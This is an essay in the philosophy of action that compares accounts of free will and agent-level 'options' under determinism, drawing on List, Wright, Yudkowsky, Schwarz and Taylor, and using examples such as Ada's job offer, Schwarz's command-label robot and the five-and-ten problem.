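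The diagram has trouble with people who are certain what they will choose. Suppose Ada sees her reasons so clearly that every physical state that realises her state of mind leads to her accepting. The agent-level state then has only one continuation, so according to the diagram she can't decline. But this is one of Hieronymi's happy cases, in which Ada is certain that she will accept and still has to choose. List could reply that openness at the agent level depends on which options are available, not on randomness, and that in our best theories of behaviour people have options they have little reason to take. This reply gives Ada the right options, but it derives them from decision theory rather than from the histories. List also concedes that if our best psychology turned out to be deterministic, it would refute this account of free will.

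### Whether the openness is only ignorance

Many readers of List object that Ada's second option exists only because the description leaves something out. Anyone who knew whether she was in p1 or p2 would know what she would do. On this view, her choice is open only in the sense that a covered coin could be heads or tails to someone who hasn't looked.

List replies that the definition of agent-level determinism mentions only agent-level states, so pointing out that the physical state fixes everything just repeats what both sides already accept. This is correct, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the definition describes ignorance. List also argues that there may be no fundamental level. List and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels could alternate between deterministic and indeterministic without contradiction, but this helps little if physics does have a bottom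 level.

List's main argument is that we can't explain behaviour without describing people as agents who have options. Suppose a passenger asks one taxi driver to go to Victoria Station and, the next day, asks another to go to King's Cross, and both do. It would be extremely hard to say in physical terms what the two journeys have in common, but they are easy to explain if we allow that each driver understood the request and chose to act on it. Scientists generally accept that something is real if their best explanations need it and it doesn't conflict with the rest of science. Quantum mechanics doesn't mention unemployment, for example, but nobody concludes that unemployment doesn't exist. List thinks we should treat options in the same way.

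A critic might accept all this but suggest that the explanations need only options the agent believes she has. List answers that decision theorists already distinguish the options a person considers from the wider set available to her, so they can't use "options" to mean only the ones she has in mind.

The argument shows that "Ada is choosing between two jobs" belongs in a good explanation of what she does. It is less clear that the explanation requires both outcomes to be possible in a sense that further physical information couldn't undermine. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, questions this requirement using a machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surround. The machine is deterministic, but small variations in the firing make both results common, so by List's standard either light can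 come on. Wright then adds a detector that measures each atom's velocity just after release. After many firings, the operators know which readings precede which light, and they can predict the light without translating between levels. Wright finds it hard to maintain that the green light could still come on once the detector has shown that the atom will go through the slit.

Wright argues that the same is true of people. Someone in London wonders on Friday night whether to visit a friend in Manchester the next day, and ends up staying at home. If the laws and the past already required the particles of her body to be in London on Saturday, it seems that she couldn't have gone, because she can't go anywhere without them. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, reaches a similar conclusion with a probabilistic model built on assumptions that List's approach commits him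 to. The table shows how probabilities might be a problem for List. If the first two histories are equally likely, the probability that Ada declines is 1/2 given her state of mind, but 0 given her state of mind and p1.

Wright's machine does show that some openness of this kind is ignorance. Suppose a hundred equally likely physical states would realise Ada's state of mind on Thursday, and 70 of them lead to her accepting. Her friend's 0.7 could then be an estimate of that share, and a scan revealing her physical state would replace it with 0 or 1. But grouping the machine's physical states also leaves its outcome open, and the machine has no options, since it never compares red with green. Ada's options must therefore depend on more than the grouping, and the obvious candidate is that she compares them.

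### What "could" means in a planning program

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, looks for the meaning of "could" in the process of comparing options. His example is an early kind of planning program that starts with a description of the present situation, a goal and a set of actions, then lists the situations it has found a way to reach. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it marks Berkeley as reachable, though it hasn't gone anywhere. It has to mark its own actions as available from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search.

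A planner can also rule out options without trying them. Yudkowsky's example is a board of 24 squares to be covered with 12 dominoes. If the squares alternate between grey and yellow, each domino covers one of each colour, so no arrangement can cover a board with unequal numbers of the two colours. Yudkowsky suggests that human brains attach similar marks to the situations they think about. People experience these marks as facts about the world, he suggests, so being able to do something feels like a property of the situation even though it comes from the search.

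Ada's decision procedure might run as follows: "If the output is 'accept', the expected utility is 0.6. If the output is 'decline', it is 0.5. The output is 'accept'." The procedure can be deterministic, but it still has to evaluate both outputs to choose one. It can't leave out the supposition that turns out to be false, because it can't identify which one that is until it has finished.

On this account, "Ada could decline" means roughly that she would decline if she rated declining best. That can be true even if it is physically impossible that she will decline, since what rules it out may be a complicated fact about how she rates things. Yudkowsky's example is a person who could step off a cliff if he wanted to, but whose brain will never choose it. The account also distinguishes what Ada won't do from what she can't do, which Herrmann's model doesn't, because it contains only what the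 agent thinks might happen. Ada is certain that she will neither sing her answer nor give it in Finnish, but she would sing it if she wanted to, whereas wanting to speak Finnish wouldn't be enough.

One commenter replies that Mars could equally be anywhere in its orbit "if it wanted to", so the phrase adds nothing. But Ada's evaluation of declining is one of the causes of what she does, whereas Mars moves without evaluating other orbits. If she had rated declining at 0.7, she would have declined. Scott Aaronson, commenting on the same post, notes that a person may never consider many of the things she could do. Ada could ask for a later start date even if the idea doesn't occur to her. "Could" therefore has to cover every act that her procedure would carry out if it considered the act and rated it best, including acts it never considers.

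In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), the computer scientist John McCarthy describes a deterministic mechanism that picks the action with the most preferred consequences, but generates its list of choices using a theory in which several actions are possible. He attributes the sensation of free will to this theory and to a person's ability to observe herself at the stage where she has identified her choices.

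A later post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, formalizes "suppose the output were this." A deterministic program proves what would follow from each of its possible outputs, then gives the output with the best proven result. Most of these theorems have false premises because the program gives only one output. But by acting, the program makes the premise of the theorem it acts on true, so the result proved for the chosen output does occur. The five-and-ten problem arises because this guarantee doesn't extend to the outputs the program rejects.

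List regards conditional readings of "could" as a watered-down version of free will, and argues that if people's options existed only in their minds, everyone who deliberated would be making a mistake. The second objection seems too strong against Yudkowsky. Ada would be right to think she could decline the job if she wanted to. She would be mistaken only if she also thought that the laws of physics leave both answers open, and a person can choose a job without a view on that.

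### What exactly an agent chooses

Even if Ada rates declining best, she may not manage to decline. She could lose her voice, or the firm's phone could be out of order. Wolfgang Schwarz uses such possibilities in *The Mystery of Agency* to ask how we should describe a person's options. A doctor, Jill, can give her patient one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve his mild skin complaint. Of B and C, one will cure it and the other will kill him, and she can't find out which. Suppose a cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −100. For Jill, giving B is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so she should give A. But B is in fact the cure, so giving B is also curing the patient. If her list of options described it that way, it would be worth 10, and the theory would favour it over A.

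So the description of an option must not contain information that the agent lacks. Schwarz concludes that ordinary acts hardly ever qualify as options. Jill can't strictly be certain that she will give drug A, since someone may have switched the packages or she may be about to have a seizure. Describing her option as trying to give drug A, or willing it, leaves a similar problem, because people can be unsure what they are able to try. Schwarz mentions the common view that someone with a severe phobia can't try to touch a spider, but suspects that phobias make such acts extremely unattractive rather than impossible.

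Another puzzle is that people evaluate each option as if nothing would have caused them to choose it. Jack can take the bus into town for £2 or hire a limousine and driver for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it would be absurd to conclude that he should hire it because he would then be rich. We judge the limousine by what would follow from hiring it and ignore what would have led him to hire it.

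Determinism makes it hard to justify how an agent evaluates options it won't take. Suppose Jocasta believes that certain deterministic laws govern the universe, and someone asks her whether they do. She wants to tell the truth, so she should obviously say yes. But to evaluate saying no, she has to imagine a world in which she says it, and that world must differ from hers either in its laws or in its entire past. If we keep the past and let the laws differ, "no" would have been true, so "yes" is no better an answer. If we keep the laws and change the past, the same problem arises when the question is instead about a past event that would have been different. If we keep both, there is no world in which she says no.

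Schwarz's answer begins with the design of a robot. Electrical signals drive the robot's limbs, and its database contains a symbol, such as X2, for each signal. Choosing X2 sends a current down a certain wire, which usually raises the left arm. X2 is a bare label that doesn't mean "raise the left arm" or "send a current down the wire". The robot learns from experience what tends to happen when it chooses X2 in different circumstances.

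This removes the difficulty about descriptions, because the label contains no information about the world that the robot might lack. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) gives the example of a command that usually moves a robot to the left. The robot thinks that if it chooses this command, it has an 80% chance of moving and will otherwise stay put. If it learns that the floor may be slippery, it might lower that chance to 50%. Suppose moving left is worth 10, staying put is worth 0 and another command is sure to be worth 6. The robot should choose the first command before it hears about the floor (8 against 6), but not afterwards (5 against 6).

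The design also explains why options look uncaused to the robot. The database records the effects of each command but not what leads the robot to choose it. The robot therefore represents its commands as interventions from outside the natural order, even though its program and circumstances cause all of them. This omission is useful because a robot that reasoned backwards from its choices might pick one merely for its association with a more attractive past.

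Schwarz thinks human beings may work in roughly this way. If so, our picture of ourselves as making uncaused choices is a convenient fiction that fits how we represent our options. List would say that the openness is real at the level of agents. Schwarz's explanation seems to account better for cases like Jack's, since it gives a reason for ignoring the causes of a choice even if the choice has them.

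One kind of case remains difficult. Suppose a demon monitors a person's brain and will strike her down if he sees she is about to choose to turn left. The command for turning left is still among her options, but she can't choose it. Schwarz is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents who have full control over their commands, and admits that this sets the counterexample aside without answering it.

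### Starting from the agent

Jessica Taylor, who worked on reflective oracles, takes an agent's observations and actions as basic and explains physical laws by what such an agent could refute. This reverses the usual order of explanation, which starts with physics and then looks for room for agents. "If I strike this match, it will light" is a claim that someone who can strike the match could refute by striking it. Similarly, the law of gravity, for a particular experiment, predicts how far an object will have fallen at each moment from whatever height the agent chooses. If the law fails at some height, the agent can discover this by choosing that height. On this view, a law presupposes someone who is able to do various things.

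Taylor uses this to argue that some claims about the agent's own behaviour can't be laws for her, because she can refute them whenever she likes. Ada can refute "I will accept" by declining, and she can refute "I will do whatever this computable function outputs" by computing the function and doing something else. The diagonal argument and Ismael's box with two lights rely on the same reversal.

The claim "I run on this computer" is different. Taylor's hypothesis is that the computer, C, always takes the same action as the agent at the same moment and receives everything the agent observes as input. To refute this, the agent would have to act differently from C at some step. It might try to work out C's action at step 1,000 and then do the opposite. But if it simulates C from the beginning, it will get the answer only after step 1,000, when it has already acted.

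A faster machine outside might calculate C's action and send the result to the agent in time. But the machine's message is also an input to C, so C's action depends on it. The machine has to send the message before it has calculated C's response to it, so it can't simply pass on the answer. Taylor concludes that free choice and determinism are compatible because of a limit on what the agent can know.

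This works if the agent has no quicker way to foresee C's action than to run C. But some programs are easy to predict. If C always takes the larger of two sums of money, an agent that knows this can tell without a simulation that C will take ten dollars instead of five. If the agent itself runs on C, it will take the ten too. By Taylor's earlier argument, it can refute "I will take the ten" at will, but it never does. In such cases "can" has to mean something like what Yudkowsky means by it, that the agent would take the five if it rated the five best. Lloyd's proof doesn't help, because it shows only that no quick method can predict every decider.

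### Choosing by what one's beliefs imply

Taylor's decision rule, subjective implication decision theory, tells an agent to choose whatever its beliefs imply will bring the most reward. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that believes it runs on C can reason like this:

1. If I choose the ten, C chooses the ten.
2. If C chooses the ten, C's hand will soon hold the ten.
3. So if I choose the ten, I will get 10.

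The same steps show that choosing the five yields 5, so the agent takes the ten. It needs only beliefs about what follows from each choice, and each belief has a clear meaning because the agent could test it. It doesn't have to work out how C's physical history would have differed if the agent had taken the five.

A belief can be testable but false. The agent could refute "If I choose the ten, I will get nothing" by choosing the ten, but if it believes this claim, it won't choose the ten and so won't refute it. Taylor later acknowledged that the rule has this problem and can avoid it by playing chicken with the universe, as earlier proof-based designs do. Starting from the agent gives meaning to beliefs about acts it doesn't perform, but doesn't ensure that those beliefs are accurate.

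The rule recommends cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, because the agent believes that its own computer and its twin's both do whatever the agent does. Taylor accepts that the rule closely resembles evidential decision theory.

### Whether anything is left for the agent to do

A commenter on Taylor's account points out that the argument excludes only functions the agent knows. An ordinary determinist claims that some function fixes what Ada does, but not that she knows it or could compute it in time. Perhaps only the whole universe can compute it, and only as events happen. Ada couldn't refute this kind of determinism by declining. The objection is sound, and it fits Taylor's own explanation of why "I run on this computer" survives. Taylor should therefore conclude that no forecast can bind someone who knows it and is free to act on it, which does not rule out the silent forecaster.

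Critics also say that if physics determines what will happen, then Ada's belief that her choice is still undetermined is false. Taylor replies that whether something is determined depends on a person's standpoint, much as an object's speed depends on who measures it. Before Ada answers, the outcome still depends on her choice, and afterwards it doesn't. But physicists mean something different by "determined". Ada is right that the outcome depends on her choice, and a determinist can agree. The comparison with speed doesn't show that the laws of physics and the past leave her answer open.

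The more serious worry is that if C's circuits explain every movement of its arm, it seems unnecessary to add an agent who also moves the arm. Taylor answers that the two explanations can't conflict. If the agent wires up a circuit today that will override C's output tomorrow, today's decision will affect the arm tomorrow and tomorrow's decision won't. If the agent does nothing today, tomorrow's decision will affect the arm. The agent and C don't push the arm in different directions in either case. Taylor also argues that physics needs agents, because scientists accept physical theories based on observations and on experiments they choose to perform.

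This shows that we need agents to explain how anyone comes to know physics, but not that agents add anything to what physics predicts. A physicist could hold that the choice of an experiment is itself a physical event. Taylor wouldn't expect the two views to predict different experimental results. The views differ in which facts they use to explain the others.

### Having alternatives and being unsure

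Yudkowsky points out that "could" has two closely related uses: expressing uncertainty and claiming an option. A person who says she could have a heart attack at any moment is expressing uncertainty. If she said she could bring one on whenever she liked, she would be falsely claiming an option. When Ada says "I could decline", she is claiming an option, but when her friend says "she could decline", the friend may well be expressing uncertainty.

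Suppose a scan on Thursday shows the friend that Ada is in physical state p1. The friend's probability that she will accept rises from 0.7 to 1, and the friend can no longer say "she could decline" to express uncertainty. But Ada's state of mind is still one that can lead to either answer, she would still decline if she rated it best, and the command for declining is still in her repertoire. If the friend keeps quiet, Ada can still treat "I will accept" as a claim she is free to refute. So the options that List, Yudkowsky, Schwarz and Taylor describe don't consist in anyone else's uncertainty about her.

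Ada's own uncertainty is harder to find in these accounts. List's histories have no probabilities. One could add some, as with the hundred physical states, but they would describe uncertainty about which state Ada is in, which she could resolve with a scanner. When she said "I don't know yet", she was talking about her choice rather than her particles.

Yudkowsky's decision procedure doesn't know its own output until it produces it. Similarly, Ada ends her uncertainty by deciding, and Taylor's agent learns C's action only by acting. But neither Yudkowsky's account nor Taylor's includes a measure of this uncertainty. If Ada's procedure has rated accepting at 0.6 and hasn't yet rated declining, nothing in it corresponds to being 70% likely to accept.

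Schwarz's model allows such a number because the agent assigns probabilities to its own commands. Suppose Ada gives 0.7 to the command she associates with saying yes, and thinks that if she chooses it, her answer has a 95% chance of reaching the firm. Otherwise the firm won't count her as having accepted. Her probability that the firm will hear a yes is then 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. She can end the first uncertainty by choosing, but she would have to check the phone line to reduce the second. Hansson calls the first kind of uncertainty agentive and the second epistemic.

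Schwarz doesn't say, though, what the 0.7 should be before Ada chooses, or what would make it the right number. The 0.7 is also her credence in a command, which is a label in her own system and not an event her friend could observe, so the friend can't have a credence in it. To compare forecasts, they have to compare the friend's figure with her 0.665.
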